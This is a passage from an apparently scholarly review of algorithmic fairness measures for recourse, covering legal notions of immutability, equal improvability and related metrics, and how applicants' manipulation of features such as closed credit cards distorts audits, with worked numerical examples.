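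A more direct solution is to treat such changes as requiring infinite effort, even though they are possible. The measure would then no longer count a single woman as close to acceptance on the grounds that she could marry. But she would still have to make up for being single. If being single lowered her score by 0.10 in the earlier example, she would need $20,000 of extra income, the same as the applicant who had defaulted. Anyone who thinks a lender should not ask her to marry should presumably object to that too. Their objection is therefore to the lender's use of marital status, which changing how the measure counts effort does not stop.

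A name is manipulable by the causal test, because changing it is easy and does not improve a person's ability to repay. But a classifier could use names as a proxy for ethnicity. If the measure counted a change of name as effort, people whose names the classifier penalised would appear to have an easy route to acceptance, and the measure would understate their disadvantage.

### Immutability in US discrimination law

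American courts have long used immutability to help decide which kinds of discrimination need special justification. *Against Immutability* (Clarke, 2015) traces two versions of the idea. The older one appears in *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), where the Supreme Court struck down rules that gave the wives of servicemen more benefits than the husbands of servicewomen. Four justices reasoned that sex, like race, is an accident of birth, and that legal burdens should be related to individual responsibility. Immutability alone has never settled the matter. The Court has given special scrutiny to laws that disadvantage non-citizens, some of whom can become citizens, but not to laws that disadvantage people because of their age.

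The newer version became prominent through a 1989 case about the army's refusal to re-enlist a gay soldier. Judge William Norris argued that immutable traits include those "so central to a person's identity that it would be abhorrent" for government to penalise someone for refusing to change them, however easy the change. Many courts later adopted this idea in same-sex marriage cases. Religion is another standard example of such a trait.

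In law, "immutable" has had three meanings, which Clarke takes from the legal scholar Michael Helfand: a person did not choose the trait, cannot change it, or should not have to change it. A trait can fit one meaning without fitting the others. A criminal record may result from a person's choices and still be impossible to change. Religion can fit only the third meaning, because a person can choose and change it. The definition in research on fairness measures uses only the second meaning.

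Clarke argues against both legal versions of immutability. The older one depends on a line between choice and chance that is hard to draw, since wealth and upbringing shape people's choices. It also pressures people to conform. Clarke cites the legal scholar Kenji Yoshino's example that antisemitic laws are no more legitimate than racist ones, even though Jews can generally hide their religion and black people can't hide their race. Defenders might say that employers may select for intelligence, even if it is innate, because it is relevant to the job. But that defense relies on relevance, so it makes no difference whether the trait is immutable.

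The newer version depends on which traits are central to a person. Many people would deny that their weight is part of who they are, and would change it if they could, so the theory offers little to people who face weight discrimination. Arguing that a criminal record is central to someone's identity could even make things worse by supporting employers who think the record shows what the person will do next. Clarke would instead ask whether a form of bias is unreasonable and systemic, and extend employment protection step by step.

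Other scholars had already defended immutability. Sharona Hoffman argued in 2011 that it is what the traits protected by employment discrimination law have in common, and that the newer version would also protect appearance, parental status, marital status and political affiliation. Richard Thompson Ford defended the older version in 2014. Anthony Enriquez argued in 2013 that the newer version resolves inconsistencies in the older one, though he warned that judges can be subjective about what is fundamental to a person. Hoffman may be right about what protected traits have in common, but that does not answer Clarke's question of why the law should protect them.

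For fairness measures, Clarke's criticism applies mainly to using immutability to decide which features a classifier may use. A bank has no good reason to consider an applicant's religion, whether or not converting would be easy, and US lending law uses a list of protected traits that includes religion. But calculating how much effort someone needs still requires information about which changes they can make. A measure could record what a person cannot change separately from what nobody should ask them to change, because evidence can settle only the first.

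### Is race a fixed attribute at all?

A data set usually records race as one feature among many, and as one that stays fixed while income or education changes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this misrepresents what race and sex are. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to competitive departments, and it disappeared when applicants were compared within departments.

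A standard causal model treats an applicant's choice of department as an effect of sex. Researchers can then hold the department fixed and test whether sex also affects admission directly. This test relies on modularity, the assumption that one causal link can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in society, so changing it would change the category itself. They compare it to going to Mass, which is part of what Catholicism is. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

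They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be wrong in the way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no wider social meaning. They argue that if sex were just a bodily trait like this, there would be no special reason to worry about sex discrimination.

Defenders of causal models reply that people can reason about the effects of a change even if it is impossible in practice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the difficulty is conceptual. A water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water, so studying what remains does not show how water would behave. Some causal methods try to account for more of the social context by separating fair from unfair paths between race and a decision. But as Phenomenal World (2019) points out, they still begin by switching race between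 white and black at the top of the diagram. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) looks for a middle way, in which race is a higher-level summary of the social facts that make it up and can still be a cause.

The objection weakens comparisons between groups more than advice to one person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from a pattern without changing the category, as a Catholic who never goes to Mass does. Likewise, one applicant can earn more without changing what her race means, and the lender can still tell her how much more she needs. The problem arises when an analyst compares the effort of black and white applicants with the same income, education and neighbourhood, and calls any remaining gap the effect of race. If living in a poorer neighbourhood is part of what being black means in that society, the comparison has already removed some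 of the disadvantage it was meant to measure.

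## How do fairness measures turn feature changes into effort?

Besides identifying which features people can change, a fairness measure must specify how much effort each change takes and how to compare groups. In *Equal Improvability*, Guldogan and colleagues set a limit on effort and compare the share of rejected people in each group who could reach acceptance within it. Other measures compare average effort or average gains, and the choice of measure can change which group appears worse off.

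### The definition of equal improvability

With h(x) for a person's score, A for the group and a threshold of 0.5, a classifier achieves equal improvability with budget δ if, for every group a,

Pr( max h(x + Δ) ≥ 0.5 | h(x) < 0.5, A = a ) = Pr( max h(x + Δ) ≥ 0.5 | h(x) < 0.5 ),

where each maximum covers all changes Δ with μ(Δ_I) ≤ δ. The parts work as follows.

- Δ is the change in the person's features. It has the form (Δ_I, 0, 0), so only improvable features move.
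- μ is a norm, a rule that turns a set of changes into one number. This number is the effort.
- δ is the effort budget, which is the same for everyone.
- The maximum is the highest score the person could reach without going over the budget.
- The condition h(x) < 0.5 restricts the comparison to rejected people.

The left side is group a's improvability, the share of its rejected members who could reach acceptance. The right side is the same share among all rejected people. Both shares count people who could be accepted if they found and made the best possible changes, whether or not they would actually do so.

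### Setting the cost of a change

Guldogan and colleagues leave the choice of norm to the user. One option is μ(Δ_I) = √(Δ_Iᵀ C Δ_I), where C is a diagonal cost matrix with a positive entry for each improvable feature. In their graduate admissions example, publishing another paper is harder than raising a grade average, so publications should get the larger entry.

Suppose the entry is 9 for each publication and 1 for each tenth of a grade point. One more publication then takes √9 = 3 units of effort, as much as raising the grade average by 0.3. Doing both takes √(9 + 9), or about 4.2 units, which is less than 3 + 3 = 6, so an applicant limited to 5 units could do both.

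Another option is the maximum norm, which counts only the largest single change. Someone who changes one feature can then change all the others by as much with no extra effort. Suppose a unit of one feature adds 0.03 to a linear score and a unit of another adds 0.04. An effort budget of 1 can raise the score by 0.07 under the maximum norm, but only by 0.05 under ordinary straight-line distance. An applicant who is 0.06 short of acceptance can therefore reach it only under the maximum norm.

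Any norm depends only on the size of the change, so raising a grade average from 2.0 to 2.2 counts as the same effort as raising it from 3.7 to 3.9, and this effort is the same for every applicant. Heidari and colleagues instead measure how far a change moves a person up the ranking within their own group. If Q_s(x) is the rank of value x in group s, on a scale from 0 to 1, raising a feature from x to x′ takes effort Q_s(x′) − Q_s(x). Suppose an extra five hours of study a week would take a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile in one group, and from the 50th to the 90th in another. The effort is 0.1 in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

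Heidari and colleagues reason that such differences between groups most likely come from social and economic circumstances. But a rank measures how rare something is, and rare things are not always hard to achieve. If few members of a group have savings accounts because they distrust banks, the measure would count opening one as a great effort for them, even if it took ten minutes.

### What the measures compare

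Four other measures turn changes into effort in different ways.

| Measure | What must be equal | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal improvability | Share who could reach acceptance within the budget | Rejected people in each group |
| Equal recourse | Average cost of the cheapest route to acceptance | Rejected people in each group |
| Bounded effort | Average gain from using up to the budget | Everyone in each group |
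| Equality of effort | Level of one feature needed for a target outcome | Everyone in each group, or people with similar profiles |
| Fair causal recourse | A person's cheapest route, compared with what it would cost them in another group | Each individual |

### Equal recourse and its outliers

In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (2019), Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues measure each rejected person's distance to the decision boundary and require the average to be nearly the same in every group. They don't specify which changes are permitted, because they want to compare groups rather than advise individuals. Their experiments also treat every feature as equally hard to change. The measured distance can therefore include changes that nobody could make.

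To equalise recourse, Gupta and colleagues move the classifier's boundary by adding a penalty for unequal distances between groups during training. They change the classifier because, if a lender only recommended harder changes to the better-placed group, people could ignore the advice and take an easier route. With linear classifiers, the penalty cut the difference between groups by 52 to 90 per cent on the training data from four data sets, and by 0 to 29 per cent on new data. More flexible classifiers cut it by 23 to 55 per cent on new data, and accuracy fell by at most about 1 per cent.

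Equalising distance can also change what the classifier rewards. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* reports a 2024 simulation that applied this penalty over several rounds. At the start of one run, rejected people had to raise one feature to be accepted, but by step 15 they had to lower both features.

Guldogan and colleagues object to comparing groups by average effort because a few extreme cases can dominate an average. One rejected person among n who needs effort M can add about M/n to the difference in average effort, however large M is, but can change the improvability gap by at most about 1/n. To test this, they added 5 per cent extreme cases to one group in artificial data, fitted a classifier for each measure, and evaluated both on the ordinary cases. The equal-recourse classifier's error rose from 0.001 to 0.020, and its improvability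 gap rose from 0.005 to 0.348. The equal-improvability classifier's error stayed at 0.001, and its gap rose from 0.001 to 0.017.

But equal improvability is robust because it does not measure how far beyond the budget people are. Suppose the rejected members of one group need $5,000, $12,000 and $15,000 of extra income, and those of another need $5,000, $40,000 and $60,000. With a budget of $10,000, improvability is one third in both groups, although the average need is about $10,700 in the first and $35,000 in the second. With a budget of $15,000, improvability rises to 100 per cent in the first group and stays at one third in the second.

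Heidari and colleagues found a similar problem in data on pupils' grades. When they compared the average effort needed to gain a given reward, the same linear model looked unfair to boys, unfair to girls or perfectly fair, depending on the reward they chose. They therefore also compared how much boys and girls could gain after subtracting effort, which requires neither an effort budget nor a target reward. However, effort and reward must then be in the same units, so someone has to decide how much effort a better grade is worth.

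### Measures that need a causal model

*Fairness through Equality of Effort* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) considers one feature at a time. Let Y(t) be the outcome people would have if the feature were set to t. For a target γ, a group's required level is the smallest t at which its average Y(t) is at least γ. Equality of effort holds if this level is the same in both groups.

They try this on US census data, with education as the feature and a high income as the outcome. The table gives the chance of a high income as estimated by two of their three methods.

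| Education | Men, causal model | Women, causal model | Men, weighting | Women, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th grade to high-school diploma | 0.498 | 0.221 | 0.513 | 0.211 |
| Some college or an associate degree | 0.741 | 0.469 | 0.736 | 0.416 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.859 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.485 |

With a target of 0.7, the causal model and the third method, a regression, both imply that men need some college and women need a bachelor's degree. Under the weighting method, no level of education gets women to 0.7, although Huang and colleagues describe the estimates from all three methods as generally consistent. The size of the effort gap therefore depends heavily on how the analyst estimates effects.

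This measure is closer to the true outcome than the others because it is based on education's effect on people's income rather than on a classifier's score. But it assumes that no hidden factor affects both education and income, and it treats every step up in education as equal, regardless of the time or money required. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) identifies the measure's reliance on a single feature as its main limitation, since one feature generally doesn't capture the whole difference between groups.

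Fair causal recourse, which von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed in 2022, covers all features and accounts for their effects on each other. It tests whether a rejected woman, for example, could have gained acceptance with less effort if she had been a man. This requires a causal model to calculate what her income and other features would have been, so it depends on the kind of reasoning about sex and race that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. The measure is also sensitive to extreme cases. When Guldogan and colleagues applied it to two normally distributed groups with different spreads, the largest difference was infinite, so they had to ignore everyone more than three standard deviations from the group average. Fang and colleagues also use a causal model but compare group averages, and they treat a gap as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of unfair treatment.

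### Bounded effort is improvability times the rejection rate

Heidari and colleagues' bounded effort compares how much people in each group could gain, on average, by using up to the budget. If the only gain is acceptance, this is the share of the *whole* group who are now rejected but could reach acceptance. For group a, call this share B_a, the rejection rate R_a and the improvability I_a. Then

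B_a = R_a × I_a.

Suppose improvability is one third in both groups, but the classifier rejects 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 60% | 30% |
| Improvability | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bounded effort | 20% | 10% |
| Acceptance rate now | 40% | 70% |
| Acceptance rate if everyone who could reach acceptance did so | 60% | 80% |

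Equal improvability holds here, but bounded effort does not. The equation also gives a theorem linking the two measures to demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates and therefore equal rejection rates. If two of the three quantities in the equation are the same in every group, the third is too, provided none is zero. A classifier that satisfies any two of demographic parity, equal improvability and bounded effort therefore satisfies all three. If it violates demographic parity, it can satisfy at most one of the other two.

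With these rejection rates, bounded effort would be equal only if improvability in the first group were half that in the second, say one sixth and one third. Rejected people in the group that the classifier rejects more often would then have half the chance of reaching acceptance, and this would count as fair under the measure. If everyone who could reach acceptance did so, both groups' acceptance rates would rise by 10 percentage points and the gap between them would stay at 30 points. If improvability were one third in both groups, the gap would fall to 20 points.

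However, equal improvability can conflict with accuracy. Guldogan and colleagues construct a case where a perfect classifier rejects 75 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, and bounded effort is equal, so by the equation above improvability is unequal. The most accurate classifier that equalises improvability lowers the threshold for the first group and wrongly accepts a quarter of its members.

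They also prove that when a single feature follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, equal improvability requires each group's threshold to be the same distance from that group's average, which also makes recourse equal. If average incomes were $50,000 and $40,000, the thresholds would have to differ by $10,000. Both groups would then have the same rejection rate, so equal improvability would amount to demographic parity.

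### Training a classifier for equal improvability

To train a classifier that comes close to equal improvability, Guldogan and colleagues minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × unfairness penalty,

where λ sets how much fairness counts. At each step of training, the method finds the people whom the current classifier rejects and calculates the best score each could reach within the budget. The penalty depends on how these best scores differ between groups. In the loss-based version, it compares how far each group's best scores still are from acceptance. The two other versions use the covariance between group and best score, and a smoothed estimate of how the best scores are distributed.

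They tested the method on three data sets:

- The synthetic data have 20,000 made-up people and two features, both improvable, with a budget of 0.5.
- The German credit data cover 1,000 people, whom the researchers divided into two age groups at thirty. The improvable features are checking account, savings account, housing and occupation, each with ordered levels. The budget of 1 lets an unskilled worker become skilled but not highly qualified.
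- The ACSIncome-CA data cover 195,665 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups are men and women. Education is the only improvable feature, and the budget is 3 levels.

The table gives results for logistic regression on test data. Disparity is the largest difference between one group's improvability and that of all rejected people.

| Data | Error, ordinary training | Error, loss-based method | Disparity, ordinary training | Disparity, loss-based method |
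|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.221 | 0.246 | 0.117 | 0.002 |
| German credit | 0.220 | 0.237 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| ACSIncome-CA | 0.184 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.006 |

On ACSIncome-CA, the rise in error means about 350 more wrong predictions among roughly 39,000 test cases, but the disparity falls from 3.1 percentage points to 0.6. On the synthetic data, a classifier trained for bounded effort came close, with a disparity of 0.006, while one trained for equal recourse only reached 0.036.

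The German results are less certain because the test set has only 200 people. The method based on smoothed estimates reduced disparity there from 0.041 to 0.035, with a standard deviation of 0.026 over five runs, so the method may have had no effect. With a large neural network, the loss-based method's disparity was 0.015 on the training data and 0.047 on the test data. This threefold difference suggests some overfitting, although Guldogan and colleagues say they saw none.

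### Who tries in the simulation

Guldogan and colleagues also simulate what happens when people respond to a classifier over several rounds. Each person has one improvable feature, normally distributed within each of two groups. The true outcome is good for the 20 per cent of people with the highest values, and each group has its own acceptance threshold. In every round, a rejected person whose feature is g below the threshold raises it by

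1 / (g + 0.25)².

The researchers argue that people close to the threshold try hardest because someone with a long way to go has less motivation. After each round, the researchers recalculate each group's average and spread, then choose new thresholds that satisfy the fairness measure as closely as possible while keeping the error rate to at most 10 per cent.

The first simulations used four starting points, in which the groups differed in average, spread or both. Equal improvability brought the two distributions together faster than ordinary training, demographic parity, bounded effort, equal recourse or fair causal recourse. In a further simulation, people improved less, and those 0.8 or more below the threshold did nothing. Bounded effort and equal recourse then pushed the groups further apart, while equal improvability still brought them closer.

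The assumption that people near the threshold make most of the effort favours equal improvability, because a measure that equalises the share of rejected people near the threshold will then tend to equalise effort too. The formula also produces some very large jumps. Someone 1 unit short of the threshold improves by 0.64, but someone only 0.1 short improves by about 8.2, which is more than four standard deviations even in the most spread-out starting group. Real applicants who narrowly missed a threshold would have little reason to go so far past it. A useful test would be whether the results hold when people stop improving once they reach acceptance, or when one group is less able to respond.

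Every improvement in the simulation is genuine, because the true outcome depends only on the improvable feature. But only the top 20 per cent count as qualified, so a person can improve and still lose that status if others improve more.

### Acceptance stands in for the true outcome

Outside the simulation, equal improvability does not measure whether the true outcome changes. Its definition includes the score h but not the outcome Y, so "qualified" means only that a person is accepted. The only safeguard is the decision to label a feature improvable, and even a correct label does not show how much a change improves the person.

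Suppose past records show that an extra $1,000 of savings goes with a 0.06 higher chance of repayment. If most of this difference exists because careful people save more, the savings themselves might add only 0.01. A rejected applicant who saves another $1,000 would raise her score from 0.46 to 0.52, but her actual chance of repaying would rise only from 0.46 to 0.47. Savings are improvable in this example, and the measure counts her as someone who could become qualified. If such applicants are more common in one group, equal improvability could hold even though the groups differ in how much their members can actually raise their chance of repaying.

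A stricter measure could require the true chance of repayment to reach 0.5 after the change, but we would then need to estimate how savings affect repayment. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), who survey more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, treat the cost of recourse as one part of whether a system explains its decisions fairly to different groups. They similarly argue that observational data cannot establish this kind of fairness without causal assumptions.

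### The burden on people who were already qualified

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, argue that measures of recourse should account for how often a classifier rejects each group and how often it is wrong, for example by rejecting people who would have repaid. Their first measure multiplies the average cost of recourse among rejected people by the rejection rate. If rejected people in both groups of the earlier example need $10,000 of extra income on average, the cost per member is $6,000 in the group with the 60 per cent rejection rate and $3,000 in the other.

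The three measures disagree about the two groups. The groups are equal under equal improvability, the first group does better under bounded effort, by 20 per cent to 10, and the cost per member is twice as high in the first group. Bounded effort multiplies chances to gain by the rejection rate, while cost per member multiplies costs by it. It seems odd to call a group better off because the classifier rejects more of its members, so cost per member is the better guide to how much the system requires of each group.

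Their second measure, social burden, takes the qualified people whom the classifier rejects and multiplies their average recourse effort by their share of all qualified people. These people already deserve acceptance, so they face this effort because of the classifier's mistake. Equal improvability groups them with rejected people who would have defaulted.

Barrainkua and colleagues also warn against looking only at gaps between groups. They train a classifier to give more weight to qualified people who face changes that take a lot of effort, without giving it anyone's race or gender. In one test on US census data, with groups defined by race, the burden on the worst-off group fell from 4.56 to 3.01, and accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.82. The gap between groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85, so the result would look worse if judged by the gap alone, even though every group's average burden fell.

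The same experiments include a classifier adjusted to satisfy equal opportunity. With groups defined by gender, its acceptance rate for qualified people rounded to 0.00 in each group. It treated men and women equally by accepting almost nobody, and was still right 80 per cent of the time because most people in the data did not have a high income. Equal improvability carries a similar risk, since a classifier can close the gap between groups by making acceptance harder to reach for the group with better chances.

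Social burden is harder to use in lending than in this experiment because it requires everyone's true outcome, which the census data include but a lender's records do not. Barrainkua and colleagues also measure effort as the distance between feature values and don't separate improvable from manipulable features.

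## What happens when manipulable features are counted as effort?

The definition in *Equal Improvability* allows only improvable features to change. If it also allowed manipulable features to change, an analyst could find two groups equally able to reach acceptance even though one has far fewer chances to become qualified. The best-response model of Chen and colleagues can be used to calculate how this happens.

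### Two ways to raise a score

Suppose a lender's score adds together an improvable feature, such as income, and a manipulable one, such as the number of credit cards an applicant has closed. One unit of either adds one point. Changing the first by a units and the second by m units costs

√(a² + 0.2m²).

A unit of improvement by itself therefore costs 1, and a unit of manipulation costs √0.2, or about 0.45. Chen and colleagues use 0.2 in their experiments. They assume manipulation is easier, just as memorising answers to coding problems takes less work than learning to program, but they did not measure how much easier.

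An applicant who is 1.5 points short could reach the threshold in any of these ways:

| Route | Improvable change | Manipulable change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving only | 1.5 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Manipulating only | 0 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Cheapest mix | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.61 |

The mix has a lower total than pure manipulation because, under this formula, a small change to a second feature adds very little. The total is lowest when m is five times a, because at that point a little more of either change would add the same amount. The applicant's score rises by 1.5 points, but only 0.25 points come from a change that affects repayment.

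### How people respond to a linear score

Chen and colleagues derive the cheapest route for any linear score. If a person is g points short and can change only the features in some set F, the cheapest route costs

g / √Ω_F.

Ω_F depends on how much weight the features carry and how easy they are to change. When the costs of different features don't interact, each feature adds its squared weight divided by its cost entry. Here the improvable feature adds 1²/1 = 1 and the manipulable feature adds 1²/0.2 = 5. If the applicant can change both, Ω is 6 and the cost is 1.5/√6, or about 0.61. Each feature's share of the points gained equals its share of Ω, so one-sixth of the points come from improvement and five-sixths from manipulation.

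A person makes the change only if its burden is no more than 2, which is what she gains by going from rejection to acceptance. Someone who could only improve would close a gap of up to 2 points, while someone who could also manipulate would close one of up to 4.9.

Chen and colleagues prove that if a classifier gives any weight to a manipulable feature, everyone will manipulate except people it already accepts and people for whom acceptance would cost more than 2. Those who manipulate include people who could have gained acceptance within that limit through improvement alone. The paper describes this group as almost everyone, which is slightly too strong.

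They also prove that anyone who can gain acceptance by improving can do so by combining improvement with manipulation, but not the reverse. For an applicant who is 3 points short, improving enough to be accepted would have a cost of 3, which is more than acceptance is worth to her. The lowest-cost combination has a cost of 1.22, so she chooses it and the lender accepts her.

Another result concerns two groups with the same cost of improvement but different costs of manipulation. If two people have identical features, the one from the group with the higher manipulation cost faces a higher total cost to gain acceptance. Suppose the cost entry for manipulation is 0.8 in her group and 0.2 in the other. Closing a gap of 1.5 points then costs her 1.00, compared with 0.61 for the other person. But she also improves by 0.67 points rather than 0.25, because manipulation has less of an advantage over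 improvement for her. She ends up better qualified, which a comparison of costs alone would miss.

The model assumes that applicants know the classifier exactly and have one chance to respond. Real applicants know less, so some will manipulate less than the formula predicts.

### An audit of two groups

Suppose an analyst uses this score to check whether two groups have equal chances of reaching acceptance. Each group has three rejected applicants, and the effort budget is 1.

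| Group | Points short | Effort, improvable feature only | Effort, both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| A | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.61 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| B | 2.3 | 2.30 | 0.94 |

If only the improvable feature counts as effort, two of the three people in group A can reach acceptance within the budget and nobody in group B can, a gap of 67 percentage points. If both features count, all six people can, and the audit no longer shows the gap.

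The applicants are the same in both calculations. Counting manipulation divides everyone's effort by √6, which has the same effect as raising the budget from 1 to 2.45. The analyst could recover the original result by cutting the budget to 0.41. But the analyst would have to know the factor, and a single factor works only if manipulation is equally easy for both groups.

Counting manipulation can also create a gap. With a budget of 0.3, nobody in either group can reach acceptance by improving, so the groups look equal. When both features count, one person in group A can reach acceptance within the budget, but nobody in group B can. In this example, average effort is less sensitive to which features count. When only improvement counts, the average is 1.10 in group A and 1.93 in group B. When both features count, the averages fall to 0.45 and 0.79, so the difference shrinks but does not vanish.

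Suppose the number of points each applicant is short also measures how far she is from being qualified. When everyone makes the change that takes the least effort, each applicant closes the whole gap in her score but only one-sixth of the gap in her qualifications. The lender accepts all six, although none is qualified. The applicant who was 0.5 points short could have become qualified with 0.50 units of effort, well within the effort budget. Instead, she uses only 0.20 units and remains 0.42 points short of being qualified.

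In *Fairness of Learned Classifiers under Performative Effects*, Günlük, Góis and colleagues propose measuring improvement and gaming separately. Their "improvability" is the proportion who improve their true outcome when they respond to the classifier, among people who could have done so. This differs from the share that equal improvability compares. Their "gaming" measure is the classifier's acceptance rate among people whose true outcome is still bad after they respond.

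In the example, two people in group A could have become qualified and neither does, so improvability in this sense is zero. Nobody in group B could have become qualified, so improvability can't be calculated there. Gaming is 100 per cent in both groups. These figures show that the classifier rewards the wrong changes, which the audit counting both features would miss. The original gap is still missing from them, because improvability is calculated only for people who had a chance to improve. An auditor would therefore also need to compare how many people in each group had that chance.

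### What applicants get for their effort

Manipulation can take less money and time than improvement but still require both. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) note in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that even creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines just to raise their scores. In *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, Keswani and Celis (2022) give the example of students who retake an admissions test, paying for each attempt, and submit only their best score.

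An applicant who gets a loan by manipulating a feature may be worse off than if the lender had turned her down. Milli and colleagues point out that lending to someone who will default can do that person lasting harm. The default may also lower her score the next time she applies.

She may not get the loan at all if the lender retrains its model before she reapplies. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, illustrate this with a hospital that screens visitors for Covid. In their simulated population, half the people are vaccinated, and 91 per cent of the vaccinated are free of Covid, compared with 9 per cent of the unvaccinated. The presence or absence of symptoms matches infection status 95 per cent of the time. A model fitted to 2,000 of these people admits everyone without symptoms and rejects everyone with them.

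In the example, hiding symptoms with cough drops requires an effort of 0.1, and getting vaccinated requires 0.5. A system that recommends the easiest way to gain admission therefore recommends cough drops to every rejected visitor. The model then admits everyone who follows this advice, although about 95 per cent of them still have Covid.

König and colleagues then fit a new model to combined data from 2,000 people before the advice and 2,000 people after it. Because many infected people now show no symptoms, the new model gives symptoms less weight and rejects unvaccinated people whether or not they have symptoms. The probabilities in the example imply that only about 13 per cent of the people who took cough drops were vaccinated. The new model would reject the other 87 per cent, even though they followed the hospital's advice.

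A lender could learn the same lesson when borrowers who had closed cards began to default. If it guarantees to accept people who follow its advice, it must lend to some it has reason to think will default. If it gives no guarantee, applicants may spend months on changes that no longer count. König and colleagues argue that advice which makes people better qualified avoids this dilemma, because any accurate model should reflect the improvement.

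### Advice aimed at the true outcome

Their method searches for the easiest action that gives a person at least a chosen probability, γ, of a good true outcome. In the Covid example, it would recommend vaccination. Calculating this probability requires a causal model that includes the true outcome as well as the features. Earlier causal methods for recourse were designed only to get a person accepted.

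An applicant who improves also needs the classifier to accept her. König and colleagues show that if no hidden factor affects both the features and the outcome, the classifier's predictions stay accurate on average when people change a cause of the outcome. Vaccinated people remain less likely to have Covid, no matter who persuaded them to get vaccinated. Cough drops suppress symptoms without curing the disease, so having no symptoms becomes a less reliable sign of health.

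This gives a lower limit on the probability of acceptance. Suppose the advice gives people a 95 per cent chance of a good outcome, so that their average score after following it is 0.95. The threshold is 0.5. If a share η of them gain acceptance, those people score at most 1 and the others at most 0.5. The average can reach 0.95 only if

η + 0.5(1 − η) ≥ 0.95,

so η must be at least 0.9.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated data sets, with 10 runs of 200 people each. They used simulations because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person after a different action. In one data set, all three features cause the outcome. In another, two features are causes and the third is an effect. The other two concern programmers' skill and Covid screening. The table compares advice aimed at acceptance with advice aimed at improvement. Both methods targeted a 95 per cent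 chance of success and used the full causal model.

| Data | Aim of the advice | Good true outcome | Accepted by the original model | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes | Acceptance | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| Three causes | Improvement | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Two causes, one effect | Acceptance | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| Two causes, one effect | Improvement | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
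| Programming skill | Acceptance | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programming skill | Improvement | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | Acceptance | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Covid screening | Improvement | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

In the programming data, the lowest-cost way to gain acceptance is to tidy up a profile on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for example by adding contributions. Advice aimed at improvement is to get a degree or more experience, which has about a hundred times the cost. This ratio follows from the costs the researchers chose, which are 5 for one more unit of experience or education and 0.0001 for one more contribution.

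The first data set is the most relevant to equal improvability. All its features are causes, so nobody can game the score, yet only about half the people who follow the acceptance advice end up with a good outcome. This is because the advice stops once the score reaches 0.5, which means an even chance. Equal improvability uses the same threshold, so someone who counts as able to become qualified may also have only about an even chance of repaying.

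König and colleagues conclude from the refitted models that people who follow advice on how to get accepted risk rejection later. The evidence is mixed, since the refitted models accepted 99 per cent of these people in the Covid data. The models were also refitted to the original data, so the results show only whether equally accurate models agree with each other. The hospital example better shows what happens when a model is trained on data from people who gamed the previous one.

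All these results assume correct causal knowledge, which König and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available. A simpler version of their method needs only the causal graph, but still assumes no hidden common causes.

### When one group can manipulate more cheaply

The audit assumed that manipulation was equally easy for groups A and B. If the cost entry is 0.8 in group B instead of 0.2, an effort budget of 1 can raise a score there by at most 1.5 points instead of 2.45. When both features count, everyone in group A can then reach acceptance, but only one person in group B can. The gap between the groups is 67 percentage points, the same as when only improvement counted, but it now partly reflects who can manipulate easily. Making manipulation easier for group B would therefore close the gap without making anyone better qualified.

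Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study how an institution responds when one group can manipulate its features more easily than another. In their model, people can raise their features but not their true qualifications. The institution knows how hard manipulation is for each group but must apply the same rule to everyone. Their main example is test preparation for American university admissions, where wealthier students have better access to courses that teach test-taking tricks. The model leaves out the real content that such courses can also teach.

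Suppose anyone who would score at least 50 without preparation is qualified. Members of the advantaged group can add up to 20 points through preparation, and members of the disadvantaged group up to 10. A threshold of 70 would perfectly separate qualified from unqualified applicants in the advantaged group, and a threshold of 60 would do the same in the disadvantaged group. If the university chooses 65, it accepts unqualified people from the advantaged group who would have scored between 45 and 50 without preparation. It also rejects qualified people from the disadvantaged group who would have scored between 50 and 55. A threshold below 60 or above 70 would add errors without preventing any.

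Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general in their model. Whatever relative weight the institution gives to wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections, its best rule can err only by accepting unqualified members of the advantaged group, who can manipulate their features more easily, or by rejecting qualified members of the disadvantaged group.

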